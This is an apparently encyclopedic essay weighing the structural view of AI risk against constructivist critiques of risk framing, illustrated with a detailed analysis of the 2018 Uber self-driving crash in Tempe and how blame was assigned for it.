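# Does the structural view of AI risk already answer constructivist critiques?

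## What the structural view claims and what constructivists object to

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They mostly ask what could go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), an older field, study how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and who gets to do it. Many of them distrust the kind of questions AI safety researchers ask. They think that when experts describe a technology in terms of "risk", they make social and political choices look like technical facts. These choices include who should profit from the technology and who should put up with the harm.

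Since about 2019, some safety researchers have traced the dangers of AI beyond faulty systems and malicious users to competition between firms and states and to the pressures on the people who build the systems. This approach, called the structural perspective, gives safety researchers a reply to critics from science and technology studies (STS). If it already covers what those critics find missing, they are arguing with a position that safety researchers have given up. If it covers only part, the rest matters well beyond universities, because companies and governments now write safety plans and laws in terms of risk and can easily leave out questions that don't fit those terms.

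### From accidents and misuse to structure

By the late 2010s, most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into accident risk and misuse risk. Accident risk means harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something. Misuse risk means harm from people who use a system unethically, for example to fake a video of a politician or to guide a drone carrying a bomb. Researchers worked on preventing accidents through interpretability (understanding what an algorithm is doing) and robustness (keeping it from failing catastrophically in new circumstances). They also discussed ways to keep powerful tools from people likely to misuse them, such as reviewing research before publication.

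In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents misses a great deal. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the machine or the machine that misbehaved. Governments and companies then focus on that step by writing ethical guidelines for engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing culpable individuals, although the chain behind it is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

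Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an example of a longer causal chain. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, Europe's interlocking railway schedules forced governments in a crisis to decide quickly and mobilise everything or nothing, which pushed states towards war even where they mainly wanted to defend themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but they need the example only to show that a technology can work as its makers intended, without deliberate misuse, and still contribute to a disaster. The example leads them to ask whether AI makes defensive moves hard to tell from offensive ones, whether it opens new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, and whether it makes a competition look more like winner-take-all.

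Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the approach structural because it deals with what social scientists call structure, the environment and incentives in which people act. The older headings, misuse and accidents, deal with agency, the conduct of a particular person or system. To tell the two apart, Zwetsloot and Dafoe imagine changing one agent. Someone thinking about misuse imagines a less malicious user, and someone thinking about accidents imagines a more patient or competent engineer. Someone thinking structurally starts by assuming that in many situations no such change would much alter the level of risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

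A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the assumption can hold. Suppose ten firms race to release similar systems, and each has an independent one in five chance of causing a disaster by skipping a safety check. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If one firm is perfectly careful, the figure falls only to 1 − 0.8⁹, about 87 percent. If new rules cut every firm's chance to one in twenty, it falls to about 40 percent, which supports changing the conditions all the firms face. But the result depends heavily on the number of firms. With two firms, the chance of disaster is 36 percent, and one careful firm brings it down to 20 percent. Real firms also react to each other, so rivals might copy the careful firm or rush into the gap it leaves. Where a few companies lead a field, the assumption therefore needs checking case by case. Zwetsloot and Dafoe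 claim it only for "many situations".

They run the analysis in two directions. One is AI's effect on structure. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after a surprise attack. AI might help a rival collect and process data well enough to track missiles and submarines that used to be secure. A government that fears losing its weapons then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. The resulting war might involve no AI system, yet AI would have raised the chance of it. They leave open how plausible this scenario is. They also find the same mechanism outside security. If AI brings increasing returns to scale, for instance, it favours big companies and so monopoly, without any accident or obvious abuse.

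In the other direction, structure affects AI, since existing markets and institutions can lead people to build or use it dangerously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which they trace partly to pressures inside and outside the company. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can alter such pressures through regulation and liability, although regulators often lack resources and competence. No overarching authority can do this between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the weapons' speed put it at a disadvantage. They conclude that safety is "not just a technical challenge but also a political one."

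### A way of looking or a kind of risk

The phrase "structural risk" caught on, and people soon used it for different things. Some treated it as a third category beside accident and misuse. Whittlestone and a co-author tried to clear this up in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post in circulation by January 2023. They wrote that structural risk is first of all a perspective one can take on any risk, by asking how far incentives made people, even competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to do something harmful. On this reading it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, because the perspective applies to every risk. One can instead ask how much structural causes contribute to a given risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

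They did accept that the perspective highlights two groups of risks. The first is AI risks with structural causes. For example, researchers who want reputation or need publications may spread models that others then use for mass misinformation, so incentives contribute to the misuse. The second is risks that hardly look like AI risks but that AI contributes to, such as the nuclear scenario, or surveillance that becomes more common because AI makes it more profitable. Both groups overlap with accident and misuse. They note that a separate category could be defined as the risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would be vague.

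In the comments below the post, a reader offered a different scale, taken from law, which grades what a person knew or should have known. It runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about) to accident. The scale doesn't include incentives, which help explain why someone knowingly risked other people's safety but don't determine how much to blame that person.

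Whittlestone and a co-author also narrowed the idea in their later post, perhaps without meaning to. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had written of "political, social and economic structures", but Whittlestone and the co-author treated structural factors simply as incentives. This narrower view is easier to apply and fits work in economics and game theory, but it leaves less room for what STS scholars study most, such as habits of thought and the power to define a problem.

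People still used the term loosely. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post of 30 January 2023, recommends the *Clarifications* as a primer but opens with the kind of estimate that the primer advises against: that the large majority of existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) is structural, "like climate change". The post expresses dismay that so few people saw it this way, even among researchers who worry about existential risk.

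Later in 2023, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published an overview of catastrophic AI risks under four headings. Two of these, AI races and organizational risks, were structural causes, and the others were malicious use and rogue AIs. Hendrycks and colleagues also described how one risk can lead to another, for example when a race leads a company to spend less on information security, somebody leaks a model, and a malicious user gets hold of it. They called AI safety a sociotechnical problem, involving people, organizations and rules as well as machines, and argued for broad social measures alongside technical research.

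That did not end the complaint. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) still describes the split between misuse and accident as common, and faults it for neglecting structural risks. Barkett, Graham and colleagues wrote in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026) that work on AI risk had focused mostly on what systems might become capable of, and far less on whether the institutions building them tend to drift towards failure. The structural view has been available since 2019, but people close to AI safety keep reporting that their colleagues underuse it. An STS critic may therefore be wrong about the idea but right about the field's daily practice.

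### Constructivism and the critique of risk

Constructivists about technology hold that technical development follows no fixed path, so machines could have turned out differently. Brey (1997) sets out the typical account in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*. Groups with different interests and ideas, called relevant social groups, dispute what an artifact is for and how well it works. While several readings of the artifact remain open, it has "interpretive flexibility". Closure occurs when the groups come to agree and the settled design is no longer controversial. This account opposes technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than people steer it.

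Brey separates a strong version of constructivism from a mild one. Strong constructivists accept only interpretation and negotiation as causes, and never explain anything by a technology's real properties. Mild constructivists accept that technologies have properties and effects, and study how social choices produced them. This difference matters for AI risk because only the mild version is compatible with the railway example, in which a transport system pushes governments towards war. A mild constructivist would add that military planners drew up the mobilisation timetables and could have drawn up different ones.

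Not everyone who wrote the classic STS criticisms of risk is a constructivist in this sense. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, attacked constructivists in 1991. According to Brey's summary, Winner charged that they disregard the consequences of technical choices, overlook people who never had a say, miss deeper cultural and political dynamics, and take no moral stand. Winner does share their interest in how a problem gets its name.

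Winner, in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), contrasts the words "hazard" and "risk". A hazard is something people try to remove, such as a deep pit beside the path where children walk to school, which the responsible party should fill or fence. A risk is something people weigh and sometimes take, as investors and gamblers do, because they hope to gain. So people who agree to discuss pollution as a risk have already tacitly conceded that it brings some good and that they share in it. Delays follow as assessors apply scientific standards of proof to the suspected harm, find the evidence uncertain and wait for better research, and as economists add up the cost of a remedy. Winner calls the effect conservative because it favours existing industrial practice. He compares environmentalists who enter a risk debate to a greenhorn in Las Vegas playing poker against a stacked deck, though he accuses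 nobody of stacking it on purpose and grants that many risk assessors have noble aims.

Winner advises trying other names before "risk". Dangerous factory work, for example, could count as a matter of social justice. Everyone knows that society distributes wealth unequally, so a study showing that it also distributes workplace dangers unequally adds little. But he finds "risk" an entirely suitable word when a practice and its effects are very uncertain, as in early research on recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining genetic material from different sources). AI safety researchers could reasonably claim the same exception. Winner also warns that people who had learned to ask whether a lethal microbe might escape from the laboratory could keep asking only that, even after the question had become whether humans should direct their own evolution.

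The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner gave a more exact account of how people make something into a risk. Hardy and Maguire (2020), in *Organizations, Risk Translation and the Ecology of Risks*, take from his 1992 work the three parts that a risk needs: an object that supposedly poses it, a possible harm, and an alleged causal link between the two. Somebody has to connect these parts, and could have chosen a different object. After a crash, the object might be a camera, a driver, a company's deadline or the absence of a law. Hilgartner argues that this choice is political because changing the object can "redistribute responsibility for risks", change who makes the decision, and settle who has a right or a duty to act. Hardy and Maguire illustrate such shifts with a supermarket's slippery-floor sign, which protects shoppers from falling and also protects the supermarket from a lawsuit, because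 a shopper who slips anyway was warned. Boholm and Corvellec (2011), in *A relational theory of risk*, add that a risk also needs an object at risk, something people value. Anyone who describes a risk has therefore already decided what deserves protection.

Environmental campaigners have used risk arguments against powerful industries, often with success. Brian Wynne's *Risk and Environment as Legitimatory Discourses of Technology* (2002) argues that even these campaigners assume more science will resolve whatever uncertainty a risk assessment turns up. Wynne thinks making risk science more open and inclusive does not help much either, because it draws attention away from the "upstream" stage, where companies, funders and researchers decide what to develop and where democratic accountability is harder to introduce. He concludes that talk of risk, including by reformers, by default gives cover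 and legitimacy to the privileged forces that already drive innovation.

Sheila Jasanoff's version is the most practical. *Technologies of Humility* (Jasanoff, 2003) groups risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling together as "technologies of hubris", methods that governments use to predict and control. Jasanoff finds three limits. The methods focus on what experts know and neglect what they don't, they exclude people who cannot argue in the experts' terms from political discussion, and their users learn only lessons that fit their starting assumptions. Toxicologists, for instance, kept refining their tests while assuming that people are exposed to one chemical at a time. After a factory of American design in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands in 1984, the chemical industry improved its internal accounting and risk communication, but nobody developed a way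 to assess the transfer of a technology between very different industrial cultures. Jasanoff would keep the predictive methods and add others for examining what a project is for, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how anyone can know.

### Five objections

These authors wrote about chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering, and none of them listed objections to AI safety. The grouping into five objections is this reference's own. It separates claims that critics often make together, because the structural view may answer some of them and not others.

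The objection about causes is that risk experts blame the machine or its user and leave institutions out. It is the oldest of the five objections and the least specific to constructivists. Jasanoff credits American theorists, including the sociologist Charles Perrow, with having long traced technological failures to avoidable error in large organisations. Critics of AI research still raise it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) faults the AI community for not learning from other high-risk industries, where safety work covers social, organisational and cultural processes as well as technical measures. Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies with the organisations behind the *Challenger* shuttle loss, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that an organisation can comply fully with every safety process and still cause a catastrophe.

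Constructivists also object to inevitability, meaning the treatment of competition, or technology itself, as a fixed condition. The avalanche comparison is open to this objection. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what made the slope steep, which is the right question from a constructivist's standpoint, but comparing the conditions to a mountainside suggests that nobody made them. Whittlestone and the co-author instead attribute the steepness to the hiking trails, which people lay out. A stronger picture of inevitability is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, borrows the term "military–economic adaptationism" from a 2015 paper by Dafoe. The term describes a selection process in which those who adopt powerful technologies survive and expand, while those who resist lose influence or disappear. If the world works this way, refusing a technology mainly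 changes who ends up with it.

Winner and Hilgartner have most to say about framing. Someone chose to call the problem a risk and decided what poses it and what is at stake, but the finished analysis rarely mentions those choices. Adding causes to the chain does not answer this objection. A researcher who blames a market instead of a vision system has chosen a new risk object, possibly a better one, and still has to defend that choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's questions about AI lean towards international security and competition. They do mention lost jobs, privacy and monopoly, but a trade unionist would probably have started with those and might not have used the word "risk".

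Another objection is that attributing harm to incentives and interactions can obscure the people who made the decisions, benefited from them and should answer for the harm. Under the one-agent test, for example, each of ten firms can truthfully plead that its own restraint would have changed little. But structural analysis can also identify particular people as responsible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports that the experts named one set of people as most vulnerable to AI risks and another as most responsible for addressing them. According to the study, without outside constraints, those most responsible "have structural reasons not to act on that responsibility". Readers could take this as an excuse or as a reason for regulation and mandatory insurance, and the structural perspective itself doesn't settle which reading is right.

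The last objection concerns the analyst's own role. Risk experts decide where objective analysis ends and politics begins, and Jasanoff complains that the public never gets to review that boundary. Winner remarks that it is often more informative to know whom an expert witness represents than what the witness knows. Wynne argues that even critical experts may help to legitimate the industry they study. An analysis that covers every other institution in the causal chain can still omit the one that employs or funds its author.

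### The structural reply

Defenders of the structural view can cite a good deal from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who wrote in 2019 that AI technologies would "both shape and be shaped by" their surroundings, a claim few mild constructivists would dispute. They described how harm can occur without a malfunction or malicious intent. They asked that social scientists and historians join the discussion of AI policy, because these scholars study how war, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone necessarily wanting it. They called safety political and proposed political remedies, namely regulation and liability at home and shared norms and institutions abroad. They also recognized that such norms need a sufficiently common definition of the problem, which partly anticipates the constructivist point about framing.

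Treating structure as a perspective rather than a category strengthens the reply. If structure were a third category of risk, alongside accidents and misuse, a critic could fairly ask what all three left out. A perspective has no such limit, so someone could examine the incentives of risk analysts, or a company's reasons for preferring one definition of harm to another, with the same questions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply to arms races. Defenders can also criticize constructivism in turn. Winner argued that it lacked, among other things, attention to the consequences of technical choices and a willingness to take a stand on them, and AI safety researchers who think structurally have both. On this version of the reply, the critics' remaining objections are suggestions for applying the perspective more widely.

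The reply succeeds on causes, at least in principle. The 2019 essay gives AI safety an account of institutions, even if Barkett and colleagues are right that too few researchers use it. The rest of the reply so far shows only that researchers could apply the structural perspective to other questions, not that they have, and the narrower definition of structure as incentives makes some applications less likely.

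Four objections therefore remain to be tested against what structural accounts contain. To answer the objection about inevitability, an account would have to show how people created the competition it describes and what could undo it. On framing, it would have to explain why it treats the matter as a risk and what another description would reveal. On responsibility, it would have to keep naming those who decide and profit, even when it attributes outcomes to many causes. To answer the objection about the analyst's role, structural analysts would have to examine their own position. In the founding essay's closing note, for example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe thank OpenAI, a leading AI developer, for institutional support. They disclosed this support openly but did not discuss how it might affect which risks researchers choose to study.

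## A fatal self-driving car crash explained in four ways

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to illustrate how existing pressures can make AI dangerous. Journalists, safety scientists and STS scholars have explained it differently, and federal investigators published enough detail for readers to check each explanation.

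### What happened

The main record of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents to prevent future ones, and it does not assign fault.

The Volvo was driving itself at 44 mph, just under the speed limit, on a route that Uber's test fleet had covered about 50,000 times. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The system tracked her from then on but kept changing how it classified her.

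| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
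| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown which way the object was moving. It then predicted the object's movement using a default for the new category. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane, and unknown objects would stay put. None of these defaults matched Herzberg's movement, because she was walking across the road from left to right. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber's developers had not programmed it to treat crossing the road as a likely goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

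The system registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to respond by delaying braking for one second, which it called action suppression. The company told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software would check the hazard or the operator would take over, although no alert prompted her to. After the pause, the car would brake if braking within Uber's limits could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not set it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

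The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber's design switched both off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with these systems on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB found that her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and that she was looking down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time. Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this account. According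 to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), they said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the "probable cause". It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors and traced them to an inadequate safety culture: poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

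### Who answered for it in law

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), reported "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why. This removed the conflict, so Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County for further review.

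Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR reported that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez had "one job and one job only". The defence lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

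### Blaming the software

The simplest technical explanation is that the car failed to identify what was in front of it. When investigators released their findings in November 2019, KPBS (2019) reported that the car had not recognised Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian and that its braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. In AI safety terms, this explanation treats the crash as an accident.

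The remedy is better software, which would probably have prevented this crash. Uber later changed the system so that it kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and could predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. When Uber simulated the crash with a later version, the car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided her.

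But Uber already knew that people crossed roads like this. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. The NTSB accepted that a system still under development will misclassify things, but criticised Uber for not providing enough other protection when that happened. The accident account identifies the faulty rule for tracking objects, but it can't explain why Uber tested software with that fault at 45 mph, at night, on a public road.

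### Blaming career and market pressure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe tried to explain the crash in February 2019, nine months before the NTSB adopted its findings. They rejected the early focus on "incredibly brittle" vision systems. They wrote that later investigations had shown that the car detected the victim early enough for the emergency brakes to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned those brakes off. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

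NTSB's findings support only part of this. The 2019 account conflates two braking systems. Fear of false alarms does explain why Uber's own software held back hard braking. But according to Volvo and Uber, the factory system was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car's brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. NTSB did not report that anyone disabled either system to impress a chief executive or to look good beside competitors. That doesn't rule out those motives, since the investigators got the technical reasons from the companies themselves.

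The claim about early detection also needs qualifying. Radar detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not predict a collision with it for the next 4.4 seconds. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much this delay mattered. When the system registered the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, at which a car needs 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 27 metres, to stop. Uber also limited how abruptly the braking could build up. With both limits in place but without the one-second pause, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Full braking at that moment, at the rate police measured on that road, would in theory have stopped the car in about 21 metres, just short of her. Uber's restrictions on braking therefore mattered,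 but only because the perception software had taken most of the available time to predict a collision, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe were too quick to dismiss the technical explanation.

Pressure did shape the test programme, though the best evidence concerns mileage and staffing. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) describes how Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive until 2017, saw competition over self-driving taxis, especially with Google, as a fight for the company's survival. Former employees recalled leaders telling operators to "crush miles", because self-driven miles were a key sign of progress in a secretive industry. By late 2017 Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week.

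That autumn, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and recorded the system's mistakes on a laptop. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made this task simple enough for the driver to do, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. Some employees heard that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, but Uber denied that cost was a factor.

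The structural remedy, regulation and liability, seems sensible here, but the assumption that changing one agent often leaves the risk much the same holds only partly in this case. It holds quite well for operators. Uber rarely checked whether they followed its phone rule, yet it caught 18 of them breaking it between April 2017 and February 2018, so replacing Vasquez with a colleague would have removed only part of the danger. The assumption does not hold for Uber itself, which could have kept the second operator, monitored the cameras already installed in its cars, or tested at lower speeds without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

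Uber did all of this after the crash. When it returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited speed to 25 mph and used a camera system that alerted supervisors when a driver looked away. Engineers from Uber and Volvo had also solved the radar and braking conflicts, so the factory system could stay on. The market for self-driving cars still existed, but Uber's managers had changed their priorities.

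### Blaming the organisation

Systems safety, the study of how accidents arise from whole systems rather than single faulty parts, accounts for these decisions better. Carl Macrae's *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022) reanalyses the public investigation reports on the Tempe crash and sorts the sources of risk into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or could know) and cultural. In this scheme, structure is one source of risk among several, and researchers look for it alongside technical faults.

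Joshua Kroll and three co-authors argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety is an emergent property of how parts interact, so testing each part alone cannot establish it. An accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. Much of the Tempe crash fits this description. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and its braking followed the rules Uber had given it.

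Each of Uber's decisions also looks defensible by itself. Holding back the brakes prevented needless emergency stops, switching off Volvo's system avoided radar interference, and the tablet simplified the second operator's task. But each decision removed a layer of protection, and together they left one person as the main safeguard in an emergency. The NTSB cited research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and get worse as the system gets more reliable. Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

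Nobody at Uber had the job of seeing how these decisions combined. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager but lacked experience in safety management. Supervisors seldom watched recordings from the cameras facing the operators.

According to Wired, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash to warn them of safety problems. He complained that some operators seemed poorly trained and that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He asked for a second operator in each car and suggested shrinking the fleet.

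Kroll and colleagues recommend having senior staff responsible for safety, traceable decisions, and a culture that rewards people who persistently expect the worst. Uber adopted measures of this kind after the crash, including an independent safety department and a way for any employee to request a halt to testing. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators evaluate developers' safety reports and make submitting them mandatory, which it was not at the time, and that Arizona approve test plans before issuing permits.

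This account explains more of the recorded facts than the previous two, and its remedies are the most specific. But the NTSB, in applying it, takes the testing as given and asks how to make it safer. Kroll and colleagues also count political and economic forces, and the interests of everyone affected, as parts of the system. Even so, an organisation could follow most of their advice without asking the people who live near a test route whether they want it there.

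### Asking who agreed to the experiment

Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science and technology at University College London, opens *Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020) with a chapter titled "Who Killed Elaine Herzberg?". He first observes that Herzberg did not know she was part of an experiment. He accepts that she should not have been in the road and that Vasquez should have been watching it. Crash investigators call such factors proximate causes. Stilgoe adds "more distant choices" about how companies and governments develop technology. He writes that Uber claimed to be in a race with other manufacturers and chose to test quickly and cheaply. Stilgoe presents the race as Uber's claim, which leaves open whether it forced the company to test this way, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat competition as a cause.

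Wired recounts how Tempe's roads became a test site. Doug Ducey, Arizona's governor, wanted to attract technology companies and in August 2015 signed an order allowing self-driving tests on public roads. His staff worked closely with Uber, which sometimes suggested tweets for the governor's office. One staff member, writing to Uber, called a state law on ride-sharing "your bill". In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Ducey invited Uber to Arizona within hours, and the cars left for the state the next day.

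Arizona did not require developers to apply before testing a self-driving car with an operator inside, so state officials never reviewed Uber's safety arrangements, and residents had no hearing at which to object. At the time of the NTSB's 2019 report, any other developer could still test there as Uber had.

The STS approach also questions the term "jaywalking", which the other accounts take for granted. Jaywalking is a legal category, and Uber's software in effect built it in by giving pedestrians a likely crossing goal only near a crosswalk. The road itself was less clear, because the central strip where Herzberg crossed had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, beside signs telling people not to cross. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after her death. Treating Herzberg as a jaywalker made the crash seem partly her fault. Stilgoe notes that Tempe's police chief told a newspaper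 the day after the crash that it would have been hard to avoid. The chief's investigators later calculated that a driver watching the road could have stopped more than 40 feet short of Herzberg.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist of technology Madeleine Clare Elish, offers an explanation of why blame settled on the operator. Drawing on older cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the paper compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect its passengers. When the system fails, the human takes the moral and legal blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. This fits the legal outcome in Tempe well, because the operator got a criminal conviction while prosecutors cleared the company. Uber had also designed its system to leave the hardest moments to her without warning.

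But Vasquez was more than a buffer, because she could take control at any time and knew the rule about phones. The NTSB estimated that Herzberg would probably have survived if Vasquez had been watching the road. Elish's idea is a good reason to look beyond the operator, but it doesn't show that the operator did nothing wrong.

This account suggests that the public should have a say before a company tests on its streets, and that the law should hold those who design and approve the tests responsible. It is much less useful for engineering, because the software would have failed in the same way even if residents had voted for the tests. It does explain why the person who died had no say in the arrangement and why the person convicted had little say in how it worked, facts that the other accounts mostly leave out.

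### Whether "accident" or "structural" lets people off

AI safety researchers have also argued about blame. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger objected that calling something "accident risk" absolves the people who research, develop and deploy a technology. Krueger wrote that they should have known better and that good intentions are no excuse.

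Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the words have the opposite effect when a company deploys a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" suggested to him that the problem lay in the structure and that "no specific person or organization" was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point and conceded that there was a rhetorical case against the term. But he still thought "structural" often described reality better, because talk of accidents leads people to think that developers only need to be more careful, even though incentives push them to be less careful.

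Krueger and Shah could both cite the Tempe crash. In a statement added to the NTSB's findings, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the crash was "not an accident" because it was predictable and avoidable. That is close to Krueger's view of the word "accident". Yet the same document is officially a Highway Accident Report, and it sets out Uber's failings at length, as Shah would expect. In their 2019 account of the crash, Zwetsloot and Dafoe present the engineers mainly as people under pressure, mention the chief executive only as a source of that pressure, and leave out Vasquez and the state of Arizona. This also fits Shah's concern about the word "structural".

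In this case, the structural view largely answers the objection about causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked for causes beyond the camera and the driver before the official investigation had finished, and the NTSB and *Wired* later confirmed that the causes went well beyond both. They got some of the mechanism wrong, and systems safety, which is older than the structural view of AI, explains the company's part more fully. But a critic can't fairly accuse Zwetsloot and Dafoe of blaming only the machine or its user.

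The objection about responsibility still stands here. Zwetsloot and Dafoe favour legal liability, so their approach allows them to ask who should pay. But their account of Tempe doesn't connect market pressure to the people who cut the second operator, set the mileage targets or waived the permits. Without those names and decisions, Uber's managers could use "market pressure" as a defence as easily as others could use it to accuse them. It was of little use to Vasquez, who was the only person convicted even though her lawyer raised Uber's failings in court.

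## Japan's return to firearms and the case for technological determinism

Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted competition among the causes of the Tempe crash without asking where the competition came from. Constructivists object to this kind of explanation because it treats something people made as a fixed condition. But Dafoe already knew the objection well. He started his doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for science and technology studies, and in 2015 he defended technological determinism in one of the field's journals, *Science, Technology, & Human Values*.

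Dafoe later became founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and then joined Google DeepMind. In 2025, when he was its director of frontier safety and governance, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that as a student he had wanted to explain very large patterns in history. For example, West Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war paths of economic growth soon after the Second World War, and archaeologists usually find simpler societies the deeper they dig. His department told him that such explanations were technological determinism, a straw man that no serious scholar defended.

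### A critic's term

In *On Technological Determinism*, Dafoe (2015) searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" within three leading STS journals and reviewed the 20 highest-ranked references from each. He concluded that people mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims.

The survey is better evidence about the label than about the ideas behind it. A historian who thinks machines shape society has good reason to avoid a word that colleagues treat as an insult, and Dafoe's search would then miss their work. But scholars with no stake in Dafoe's argument also describe the term as an insult. Peters, in *You Mean My Whole Fallacy Is Wrong*, places it in a "large lexicon of academic insults", among conditions that critics diagnose in people who don't know they have them.

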